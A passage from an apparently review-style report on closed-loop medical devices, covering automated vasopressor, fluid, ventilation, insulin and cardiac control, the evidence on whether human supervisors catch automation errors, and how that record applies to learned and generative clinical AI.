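| Four drugs at once, for heart surgery | 9% | Manual control managed 15.5% |

The rows come from different patients with different sensors, so ranking them would not be fair. The comparisons with manual care are more useful. Patients had low blood pressure less than 2% of the time with PID controllers, compared with 12 to 26% with manual control. Spataru and colleagues also found that automated noradrenaline reduced the time outside the target by about 15 percentage points.

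Low blood pressure during surgery is associated with organ damage and death, but sicker patients are more likely to have it, so correcting it may not prevent all the harm. Khan, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic stability during cesarean delivery*, describe doctors as uncertain whether automated or manual control is better during caesareans. Trials tend to exclude the patients at highest risk. *Development and evaluation of an automated phenylephrine delivery system*, for example, excluded people with severely weakened hearts and those having heart surgery.

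### How vasopressor systems fail

Felippe and colleagues group the failures into those of the sensor, the algorithm and the connections between devices.

An ordinary arm cuff gives a reading about once a minute, and blood pressure can fall a long way between readings. If the patient shivers, the cuff may give no reading. A finger cuff measures pressure at every heartbeat but depends on blood flow to the finger. Vasopressors narrow blood vessels, so they can degrade the signal used to control their dose. A sensor inside an artery is the most reliable, but it can give false readings if staff position it badly, and not every patient needs one.

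Suppose the last reading before a blood pressure cuff failed was 10 mmHg below target, and the software keeps using it. A PID controller will treat the shortfall as persistent and keep adding drug, even if the real pressure recovered minutes ago. Felippe and colleagues accept holding the last value for a very short gap in readings but call it hazardous for a longer one.

A more sophisticated algorithm can perform worse when the signal is poor. DIVA chose between two drugs according to blood pressure and heart rate, measured with a finger cuff. Its successor, ADIVA, also gave the drug faster when pressure was falling and slower when it was rising, roughly as an attentive anaesthetist would. The typical gap between measured and target pressure grew from 9.5% with DIVA to 13.1% with ADIVA, and pressure fluctuated more. ADIVA was probably reacting to noise in the signal as if it were a real trend.

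The third group of failures comes from communication and timing between devices, not from medical factors. In two of the studies, the controller and the pump lost contact or processed each other's messages incorrectly, and dose changes arrived late or not at all. Even when every device works correctly, a controller tuned for one monitor and pump may start to oscillate with slower ones because of the added delay, with no change to its code.

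Felippe and colleagues conclude that "human supervision remains essential across current platforms". They count a range of arrangements as supervision, from systems that only advise to highly autonomous ones with an emergency override. They do not recommend that someone approve every dose, and they warn that waiting for confirmation can bring back the delays automation was supposed to remove.

With a sensor in an artery, a PID system takes 10 to 30 seconds from detecting a change to affecting the patient. If a clinician took two minutes to approve the adjustment, the total delay would be at least 130 seconds, which is no faster than treating the patient by hand.

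The evidence on how well people supervise these systems is much less clear. Studies seldom report how often clinicians overrode the controller, why, or how quickly they took over, and Felippe and colleagues want future trials to record all three. Until then, the case for supervision rests mainly on the known faults and on the lack of a safe way to leave a vasopressor running unattended. These reasons justify keeping an anaesthetist in the room, but a hospital cannot use them to work out how many patients one person could safely supervise.

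### Fluids

Clinicians have kept more control over fluid systems. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* compared ten of them in 2022 and found that none set its own target. Some only advised, some needed a clinician to approve each dose, and some gave fluid by themselves. The algorithm can be almost identical in all three. Removing a confirmation button may be enough to make an advisory product autonomous, and that change deserves new safety evidence even though hardly any code has changed.

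The automatic fluid controller in Joosten and colleagues' trial predicted whether extra fluid would make the heart pump more, gave 100 mL over about six minutes, measured the result and corrected its next prediction. The daily limit was 33 mL per kilogram, or about 2.3 litres (23 doses) for a 70-kilogram patient. The anaesthetist could stop a dose or give more fluid, particularly during sudden bleeding, when 100 mL steps would be far too slow.

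### Breathing and oxygen

The ventilator in the same trial adjusted the size and rate of each breath to keep exhaled carbon dioxide between 32 and 38 mmHg. Patients in the automated group spent less time with too little carbon dioxide, a sign of too much ventilation. The trial did not test whether this control alone made patients healthier.

Exhaled carbon dioxide is usually a good guide, but it can mislead. Seger and Cannesson list a badly placed breathing tube, a disconnected circuit and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) among the events that distort it. A large clot reduces blood flow to the lungs, so the patient exhales less carbon dioxide and more builds up in the blood. A simple controller would treat the low reading as a sign of too much breathing and wrongly slow the ventilator. As with the hidden bleeding described earlier, someone needs to find the cause.

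Automated oxygen control is most useful for premature babies. Too much oxygen can damage their eyes, too little can kill them, and their levels may swing many times an hour. The pulse-oximeter systems described earlier make adjustments that would otherwise keep a nurse at one cot. Automatic control generally keeps babies in the target range for longer than manual control. It is harder to establish whether it saves lives or sight, because death and sight loss are rare enough that trials would have to be very large.

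### When several controllers share a patient

Each of these loops does not account for the rest of the body, including the effects of the other loops. *Fully automated life support* shows how this can cause problems. The study connected five controllers, for fluid, carbon dioxide, glucose, calcium and acidity, to three anaesthetised pigs for 72 hours each.

Glucose and carbon dioxide were in range 98% of the time and acidity 89%, but calcium was in range only 73% of the time. The fluid controller caused some of the deviations. When it increased the fluid, calcium in the blood fell, and the calcium controller reacted late. When it sharply reduced the fluid, glucose rose because the glucose infusion was less diluted.

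Neither the calcium nor the glucose controller had broken down, but each got a new blood result only every two hours and had no information about the fluid pump. The carbon dioxide loop updated every five minutes and stayed close to its target in two of the three pigs. The researchers recommend that controllers share information, so that the calcium controller could respond to a change in fluid before the next blood test.

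The same fault could occur even if every device met its specification, which makes it hard to address for regulators that approve devices one at a time. In Joosten and colleagues' trial, the three controllers were also independent and the anaesthetist gave the vasopressors by hand, so in effect the anaesthetist coordinated the treatments. This coordination becomes more important as hospitals automate more treatments. It also becomes harder, because one person has to follow several machines that can each change the patient's condition.

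### Defibrillators and pacemakers

Implanted heart devices are the limiting case for human approval, since a cardiologist can only program them in advance and review their records. A defibrillator measures the time between heartbeats and treats the patient if too many beats come too fast. (Someone can suspend shocks by holding a magnet over the device, if they have one and know that the shocks are unnecessary.)

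A defibrillator's main error is treating a rhythm that does not need treatment, such as a fast but harmless one. A needless shock is painful and frightening. According to *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management*, two large trials showed that programming defibrillators to act quickly was not the safe choice. Doctors had tended to do this for years because it seemed safe for a life-saving device.

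MADIT-RIT randomised 1,500 patients to conventional defibrillator settings, settings that treated only faster rhythms, or settings that waited longer before treating. About 4% of patients with either alternative received inappropriate shocks or rapid pacing, compared with 20% of those with conventional settings. The death rate was also less than half as high with the settings that treated only faster rhythms as with conventional settings.

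ADVANCE III, with 1,902 patients, changed how many fast beats the device had to count. The standard was 18 out of 24, and the new setting was 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, each beat lasts 0.3 seconds, so 18 beats take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9. Those extra 3.6 seconds give many fast rhythms time to stop by themselves. Inappropriate shocks fell from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years, without more fainting or deaths. (The review also gives a rate ratio of 0.55, which implies a somewhat smaller reduction than those two figures do.)

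These trials came out in 2012 and 2013, so their rates describe older devices and may be too high for new ones. They are still some of the best evidence that a design change can make an autonomous device safer. Doctors changed a few settings in advance, and the devices made fewer mistakes without anyone becoming more vigilant.

Another improvement was to try short bursts of rapid pacing, which are gentler than a shock, first. In PainFREE Rx II, a trial with 634 patients, this pacing stopped about 70% of fast rhythms between 188 and 250 beats a minute without a shock.

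Pacemakers prevent the heart from beating too slowly and can now respond to signals besides the heartbeat. In the BIOSync trial, 127 people who kept fainting received a pacemaker that responds to signs of an approaching faint. Over two years, 22% of those with pacing switched on fainted again, compared with 68% of those with it off. Because the trial compared pacing with no pacing, it does not show how much the closed-loop feature adds to an ordinary pacemaker.

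### Adaptive brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by passing small electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. Traditionally, a clinician sets the strength and changes it at the next appointment. Adaptive versions record *beta waves*, a brain rhythm that tends to be stronger when the patient is stiff and slow, and raise or lower the stimulation to keep the rhythm near a set point. Other devices respond to the start of an epileptic seizure or adjust spinal cord stimulation for pain.

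Marks and colleagues, some of whom work for device makers, describe the clinician as "on the loop", choosing the set point, limits and fallback mode, and then reviewing the logs. The patient may be able to switch programs, fine-tune the stimulation strength or stop the stimulation in an emergency. In their view, automation reduces how often the clinical team has to act but does not reduce its responsibility.

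The limits matter because the brain's response is not proportional to the current. In one model that Marks and colleagues present, based on data from Parkinson's patients, beta waves weaken as the current rises, but the effect tails off at around 1.75 milliamps. If the clinician set a beta target lower than the patient could reach, the controller would keep increasing the current for almost no benefit, and more current can cause side effects. An upper limit on the current stops the increase even if no one notices it.

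Most of these adjustments are easy to undo, unlike a shock. If the signal fails, the device can return to a fixed strength. Doctors have used deep brain stimulation this way for decades, so this fallback is better tested than those of most closed-loop devices.

### Time, supervision and fallback

| Setting | Time to correct an error | Who is usually there | What remains if automatic control stops |
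|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia in theatre | Usually minutes | An anaesthetist | The anaesthetist adjusts the drugs by hand |
| Sedation for endoscopy | A few minutes if breathing stops | The endoscopy team | The drug wears off, but someone may have to help the patient breathe |
| Vasopressor in theatre | Minutes | An anaesthetist | The anaesthetist adjusts the dose |
| Vasopressor in intensive care | Minutes | A nurse, who may have other patients | A fixed dose until the nurse arrives |
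| Implanted defibrillator | Seconds | Often nobody with training | An outside defibrillator, if one is close |
| Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's | Usually longer | The patient | Fixed stimulation |

The defibrillator does worst on all three counts, yet hardly anyone wants a human to approve its shocks. Without the device, a patient whose heart stops pumping will probably die before help arrives, so even an imperfect machine is a large improvement. This reasoning does not justify leaving an automated anaesthetic unattended, because an anaesthetist already does that job well.

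Closed-loop systems are hardest to judge in intensive care. If a vasopressor controller loses its signal there, staff have as little time to respond as they would in theatre, but the nurse may be at another bed. Felippe and colleagues found only limited testing of these systems in critical care. A hospital that wanted to use one on a ward of ten patients would need to know how quickly its own staff take over, day and night, which a trial with an anaesthetist beside every patient cannot show.

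## Whether human supervisors catch the errors of automated systems

When a vasopressor controller fails, a nurse has to take over a job that the machine normally does and do it by hand in an emergency. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants. She argued that engineers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Both tasks are harder than the operator's old job.

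An operator who has spent months watching a machine loses the fine sense of how much to adjust and when. When she takes over, she may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, and then be unable to tell how much of the oscillation she caused and how much came from the fault. She also has little idea of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator can't prepare this way before an emergency.

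According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm is needed instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", with no good way to tell which decisions are wrong.

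She expected plants to keep their operators, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them, and she wanted engineers to support them better. Her paper relies on other people's studies and on industrial experience, so it can't be used to estimate how often a doctor would miss a dosing error. She predicted that supervisors would miss errors and lose skills, and medical researchers have since tested both predictions. The same two concerns are also behind the FDA's list of use-related hazards.

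### Following wrong advice

Most of these tests involve decision support. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. Experiments in which researchers plant wrong advice mainly measure commission errors, but omission errors are probably the bigger danger for someone supervising a closed loop.

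In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing an AI's feedback. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. These figures suggest that people can do better with an imperfect AI than without one, since participants as a whole would gain from any AI that was right more than about 26% of the time, and students from one that was right more than about 42% of the time.

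*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been with no advice.

Neither result shows whether the AI would have done better alone. An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues allows a rough comparison. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, so a radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70% of those 40.

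| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is an average of the other two, weighted 70% and 30%. The two less experienced groups did worse than the suggestions alone, because they rejected about a fifth of the good suggestions and accepted most of the bad ones. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as the suggestions alone.

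The experiment shows that a person and a machine don't automatically combine their strengths. The meta-analysis that Emanuel and colleagues cite in *JAMA* also suggests this. A supervisor needs more than general expertise to know which outputs to reject. The experiment can't show that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists do, because the researchers chose the error rate and used no real AI.

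### Does routine use of AI erode skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without. In colonoscopies without it, the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 of the procedures, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

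The study was observational, and Zhou points out that it did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier. However, the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas. That should have raised detection, which makes the drop harder to explain away.

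A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
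|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, the inexperienced doctors' rate once they no longer had the AI was not clearly different from their starting rate, so there is no good evidence that they learned anything lasting from it. The experienced doctors barely changed.

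The two studies' results differ less than they first appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian study is stronger because it was designed to test for skill loss and followed the same doctors through each phase, but three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. It is too early to say whether AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy.

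The Norwegian result is only limited reassurance for anaesthetists. A doctor using AI in a colonoscopy still steers the instrument and looks at the bowel, and so keeps practising. When a controller adjusts the propofol, the anaesthetist no longer does that task at all, which is much closer to what worried Bainbridge.

### Stopping a dose that is already on its way

Skill loss is one reason that findings about decision support apply only partly to closed loops. Another is that the task differs. A radiologist gets one image at a time and knows that each needs a judgement, while someone supervising a closed loop has to notice, among thousands of uneventful adjustments, when a judgement is needed, and by then the device may have acted. But the supervisor can also see how the patient responds and may be able to correct an error at the next adjustment. It isn't clear whether this chance to correct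 errors outweighs the difficulty of noticing them.

Direct evidence is scarce. Trials of automated vasopressors, for example, seldom report how often or how quickly clinicians intervened. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the closest experiments, a simulation with 38 intensive care doctors. The mock ward had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose an hourly dose of fluid and of a vasopressor for each. The doctor was then shown doses presented as an AI's recommendations. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves and made two of the six dangerously high or low.

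Festor and colleagues then asked the doctors the most relevant question, whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The study's abstract gives a higher figure of 92% for unsafe doses, but this includes doses that doctors did not stop but sought a senior colleague's opinion on. Seeking that opinion is sensible if a senior colleague is available before the drug does harm.

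The 83% is probably higher than a hospital could expect. A third of the doses were unsafe, the errors were extreme, the doctors had unlimited time, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. They were also asked about every dose, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice a problem unprompted. In a hospital, by contrast, a nurse may be looking after two patients and supervising a controller that has worked perfectly for days.

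The 29% is also hard to interpret because doctors disagree about the right doses in sepsis. Those in the experiment prescribed widely different amounts for the same patient before they saw any advice. A doctor who replaces one reasonable dose with another does no harm. But the 29% is some evidence that supervisors will often intervene when they have their own view of the treatment, whether or not the machine is wrong.

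Eye-tracking glasses worked for nineteen of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the dose was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. In one of the unsafe cases, the "nurse" also argued with each doctor's decision. Two doctors, both junior, had planned to stop the dose but then allowed it. Two are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that supervisors on a ward face pressure from colleagues as well as from the machine.

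Supervisors can have information that the controller lacks. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* points out that staff may recognise a brief sensor failure and ignore the reading, whereas a controller that cannot detect the failure will act on the reading. A nurse who has just moved a patient's arm knows why the blood pressure reading jumped. This is a good argument for supervision, but it doesn't measure how often staff notice such errors.

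### Sleeping through the alarm

Insulin users rely on an alarm to know when to check their devices, rather than watching them continuously. The body's own warning of low glucose often fails at night. When Schultes and colleagues lowered the glucose of sleeping volunteers, only 1 of 16 people with type 1 diabetes woke up, compared with 10 of 16 without diabetes.

Buckingham, Block and colleagues (2005) filmed 20 children and teenagers with diabetes overnight for *Response to nocturnal alarms using a real-time glucose sensor*. The participants woke to 29% of individual alarms, but because alarms often repeated, they woke at some point in 66% of alarm episodes. The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, responded to 17% of alarms, adolescents to 53% and parents to 37%.

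More encouragingly, the child woke in all 11 episodes in which a separate measurement confirmed low glucose. With only 11 episodes, though, the true rate of failing to wake could be as high as about 24%. In more than half of all episodes, the separate measurement found neither low nor high glucose. Sensors have improved a great deal since 2005, so the false alarm rate does not describe current products, but children probably still sleep as soundly.

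Adults who are awake also ignore alarms. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* (Everett, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes, 515 of whom used automated insulin delivery. Of these users, 187 (36%) said they often or always ignored alarms, compared with 20% of people who had only a sensor. About half of the automated group heard alarms several times a day. Only 18% of the people invited responded. Ignoring an alarm can be reasonable if the controller is already dealing with the problem, but a user who gets into this habit may also ignore the alarm for a blocked infusion set, which the controller can't fix.

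*Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025) cites an anonymous survey in which about 25% of parents and caregivers admitted not responding when glucose alarms went off repeatedly. A common cause of nuisance alarms is a child lying on the sensor, which lowers the reading even though the child's blood glucose is fine.

Responding to a warning can also make glucose control worse. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* describes users who hear a warning that glucose is heading low and eat something, although the pump has already stopped delivering insulin. The two corrections add up and glucose goes too high. In Everett and colleagues' survey, about a third of people on automated insulin delivery said they often or always overcorrected lows.

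The pump can instead act without waiting for the patient to respond. Early versions stopped insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell below a threshold. *Analysis of glucose responses to automated insulin suspension* (2012) examined 3,128 of these suspensions. In 126, the insulin stayed off for the full two hours at night and the patient did not respond. Nobody in the study had a severe low or ketoacidosis. By the rule of three, the true risk of a severe event during one of these unanswered two-hour suspensions could still be about 2%.

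The ASPIRE randomised trial compared insulin pumps that stopped automatically with pumps and sensors that left the decision to the user, in people who had recently had repeated lows at night. Dagens Diabetes, a Swedish diabetes site, reports 1.5 night-time lows a week with automatic suspension and 2.2 without it, a reduction of about a third. This is some of the clearest evidence that a design change can prevent lows that a sleeping supervisor cannot, since someone asleep lacks most of the conditions for meaningful oversight.

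### The cost of wrongful overrides

People who eat when they don't need to, or stop a safe dose, interfere with treatment that was already correct. When a controller is very reliable, even rare mistakes like these can outnumber its own errors. Suppose 100 of a controller's million adjustments are wrong. A supervisor who checks them all catches 70 of the errors but wrongly overrides 1 in 1,000 of the correct adjustments, which is about 1,000 new mistakes.

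A supervisor who rarely makes mistakes can still add more errors than she removes. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000,000 adjustments, 100 of them wrong. The supervisor corrects 70 of the 100 errors but wrongly changes 0.1% of the 999,900 correct adjustments, which adds about 1,000 errors. The patients end up with about 1,030 errors instead of 100.

An insulin pump that acts every five minutes takes about nine and a half years to make a million adjustments for one patient. The controller makes an error about every five weeks, and the supervisor makes one about twice a week.

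If a wrongful override does as much harm as a controller error, supervision helps only while the supervisor adds fewer than 70 errors. The highest tolerable rate of wrongful overrides is therefore 70 ÷ 999,900, or about 7 in 100,000. More generally,

highest tolerable rate = (errors caught ÷ correct actions) × (harm from an error ÷ harm from a wrongful override)

The second part of the formula can reverse the result. If a device's errors were fatal unless someone caught them, and only 1 wrongful override in 1,000 were fatal while the rest were harmless, the same supervisor would prevent 70 deaths and cause one. She could wrongly override up to 7% of the correct actions before doing more harm than good. But if stopping a needed drug did ten times as much harm as the average controller error, which is conceivable for a vasopressor, the limit would drop to 7 in a million.

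So nobody can say whether supervision makes a device safer from the catch rate alone. The two rates are also linked, because a supervisor who intervenes at the slightest doubt will catch more errors and override more correct actions. With the rates from Festor and colleagues' experiment, 83% and 29%, supervision would reduce harm only if more than about a quarter of the doses were unsafe, assuming that both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. No hospital would use such a controller. (The assumption is too harsh on the doctors, since many of the safe doses they stopped would have given way to other safe doses.)

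By this calculation, supervisors do better when they check fewer actions. Suppose the device flags 1,000 unusual adjustments, including 80 of the 100 errors, and the supervisor checks only those. She catches 70 errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the 920 correct adjustments, or 46. That leaves 76 errors: 30 that she missed or never saw and 46 that she added. She wrongly overrides correct adjustments at 50 times the earlier rate, but patients are still better off than with no supervisor, when all 100 errors would get through.

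This is the main arithmetical argument for putting a person on the loop with good alarms instead of asking them to approve each action. The argument depends on the device flagging the right cases. A slowly drifting sensor will produce wrong doses that look ordinary, and neither the alarm nor a supervisor who waits for it will catch them.

### What might make supervisors better

The usual suggestions are to show clearly what the device is doing, explain its alarms, train the users and hold drills. The evidence for them is uneven, and much of it comes from devices that are not closed-loop.

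Some experimental evidence supports better displays. In *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, anaesthesia staff looked at a screen covering several patients for ten seconds, then tried to recall the condition of the two critical ones. When the screen showed each patient as an animated figure instead of numbers and waveforms, they remembered about four more vital signs and found the work slightly easier. Such a display could help a nurse who watches several beds. But the experiment did not test whether people noticed that a controller had switched to its fallback mode, so the case for a clear mode display is still based mostly on common sense.

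The controls that supervisors use also need testing. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* reports that 22 intensive care nurses completed 90% of their tasks, which met the study's goal. Yet only 45% of them set the severity limit successfully, because the button was hard to see. A redesign might fix that cheaply, whereas telling nurses to be more careful probably would not. An average success rate is also a poor basis for relying on a supervisor, who may need the button that most of these nurses failed to use.

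Explanations of an AI's advice have not reliably helped users catch its errors. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, doctors looked at the AI's explanations no more when its dose was unsafe than when it was safe. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. These explanations tried to justify a recommendation, whereas the reason for an alarm can be a plain fact about the device, such as "insulin stopped ten minutes ago". That fact would give a user who is about to eat a good reason to wait, and alarms that include such facts seem worth testing separately.

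Reducing false alarms may help more than explaining them. Giza and colleagues describe an analysis by Scheinker and colleagues of alarms set for a narrower glucose range, which would have gone off 22 to 41% more often. Requiring three readings in a row before an alarm could sound or reset removed some of that increase. If readings come every five minutes, this rule delays an alarm by ten minutes, which is acceptable for mildly high glucose but risky when glucose is falling fast. The alarms were hypothetical, so the analysis can't show whether users would have responded to them more often.

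Proposals for training supervisors are plausible but have little evidence behind them. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the AI's benefits and limits, and on the law, could have stopped the nurse from talking doctors into accepting unsafe doses, but they did not test this. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift. An anaesthetist could similarly run some cases without the controller, though those patients would lose any benefit it brings.

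Bainbridge recommended simulators where hands-on practice is impractical. Operators can learn how a process normally behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Neither kind can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Drills on a mannequin avoid this loss of trust.

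Bainbridge's last irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice at work. A hospital that buys a very good controller to save staff time may have to use some of that time for drills.

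## Whether the record of closed-loop devices carries over to learned and generative AI

Most closed-loop devices in clinical use follow rules that engineers wrote. Newer medical systems learn their behaviour from data, and some write text or operate other software. Critics of mandatory oversight can argue that insulin pumps and defibrillators already treat patients well without anyone approving each action, so regulators should not require human oversight of clinical AI merely because it is AI.

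The pump's record refutes a rule that no machine may ever act without approval, because one good exception is enough. But it is evidence about another system only if that system shares the features that made the pump safe.

### Five conditions

Automated insulin delivery has five advantages:

- a *measurable target*, so that anyone can tell from the numbers whether treatment is working
- *frequent feedback*, so that the effects of a wrong dose usually show up while there is still time to correct it
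- *bounded actions*, because the pump can deliver only insulin, and only up to a limit
- *modelled physiology*, meaning equations that predict roughly what a dose will do
- a *known fallback*, such as the patient's normal rate

A device can lack some of these conditions and still be worth having. A defibrillator often has no fallback, but the patient would probably die without the defibrillator. A new system that lacks one of the conditions needs a similar justification.

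The record also comes from favourable cases. Rokach observed that closed loops became established where a stable, continuous signal could guide them. Insulin pumps are therefore a poor basis for judging all clinical AI.

| System | Target | Feedback | Limits on action | Model of the body | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned insulin controller with a separate safety program | Glucose | Every few minutes | Dose limits | Good | Normal rate |
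| AI that adjusts blood pressure pills at home | Blood pressure | Over days or weeks | A dosing protocol | Rough | Keep the current dose and call the clinic |
| AI that screens for eye disease | None to steer towards | Usually none | Refer or don't refer | Not needed | Refer the patient |
| Language-model agent that manages general care | Often disputed | Irregular | Whatever its designers impose | Poor | A clinician, if one is free |

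### Controllers that learn

In *reinforcement learning*, engineers write a scoring system (the reward) instead of the dosing rule they would write for a conventional controller. The software tries out doses and gradually adjusts its own rule, or *policy*, to raise its total score. For insulin, it can do this on virtual patients.

The scores contain medical judgements. Suppose the software gains 1 point for each five-minute reading in range and loses 5 for each low reading. An extra hour in range adds 12 points and two low readings subtract 10, so the software would accept two low readings in exchange for the extra hour. A doctor might not, especially for an elderly patient who lives alone.

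Research in people is at an early stage. Researchers have tested reinforcement learning for propofol in volunteers and for insulin in small numbers of hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The ciprofol trial in Rokach's survey compares a learning algorithm with experienced anaesthesiologists. Small studies like these can show that a method is workable, but they can't show that serious harm is rare.

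A learned insulin controller keeps most of the pump's advantages, but nobody can read the rule that turns a glucose reading into a dose. Engineers could calculate that the simple blood pressure controller described earlier would stay stable unless a patient responded at least four times as strongly as average. They usually can't do this for a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights, so they have to test many cases and hope that the untested ones are similar.

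A *safety layer* avoids much of this problem. It is a small conventional program that checks each dose before the pump delivers it. Suppose glucose is 140 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by 50, and 0.5 units are still active from earlier. The learned policy outputs a dose of 1.5 units. To keep glucose above 80, the program can allow a fall of at most 60, or 1.2 units of insulin in total. It subtracts the 0.5 already active and reduces the dose to 0.7 units.

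Engineers can verify that the program applies this limit regardless of the policy's output, so the safety case depends on a few lines of arithmetic instead of a neural network. The review of AI-enabled heart devices recommends the same arrangement.

The program's calculation still has to match the patient's response to insulin. If one unit actually lowers glucose by 100, those 1.2 units would take it from 140 to 20. The program also relies on the same sensor as the policy, so a false reading affects both. Finally, the program needs a minimum dose as well as a maximum, because a policy that gave no insulin for a day would never exceed the maximum.

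Limits are harder to set for anaesthesia than for insulin, because patients respond so differently to propofol that no fixed range rules out both an overdose and waking during surgery. An anaesthetist is still needed even with a safety layer. For insulin, much of the existing record can reasonably be applied to a learned policy that stays within well-chosen limits, though trials are still needed to show that learning improves on an ordinary controller.

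### Algorithms that change after approval

A manufacturer can test a locked algorithm before release and know that patients will get the same algorithm. An adaptive one may behave differently after treating a few hundred people. How much this matters depends on what can change. If a controller learns only the patient's insulin sensitivity and must keep its estimate between 30 and 70 mg/dL per unit, engineers can test it across that range, but they have no comparable range to test if it can retrain a whole neural network.

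In the United States, manufacturers can get approval for some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be good enough. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

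For example, a plan might let a company retrain its pump's meal detector every year if the new version causes at most 5% more low readings in simulation than the previous one. Ten updates that each used the full allowance would raise low readings by 63%. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this. The plan would not cover using the pump in pregnancy, because that changes who the device is for and its target glucose range.

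A change plan covers updates that the manufacturer chooses and tests. It is a poor fit for an algorithm that rewrites its rules while treating a patient, because nobody tests the new rules before they take effect.

### Diagnosis without a second reader

Some diagnostic AI already works without a clinician reviewing each result. IDx-DR, the retinal screening tool that Price discusses, tells the clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. The FDA authorised it in 2018, after a trial in primary care clinics had compared its results with expert readings of retinal images.

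The main argument for such tools is access. According to MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop*, the American screening rate for diabetic eye disease is around 15%, and Paul Testa, chief health informatics officer at NYU Langone Health, argues that full automation could bring it close to 100%. That is optimistic, since patients still have to come in for the photograph, but a clinic that can give the result on the spot removes one reason for missing the test.

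Oxipit's software reports normal chest X-rays by itself and takes them off the radiologist's list. Skin Analytics claims that clinicians can "rely" on the output of its skin lesion assessment software instead of reviewing it. Hardian Health says this bolder claim requires more evidence, but gives no accuracy results for either product.

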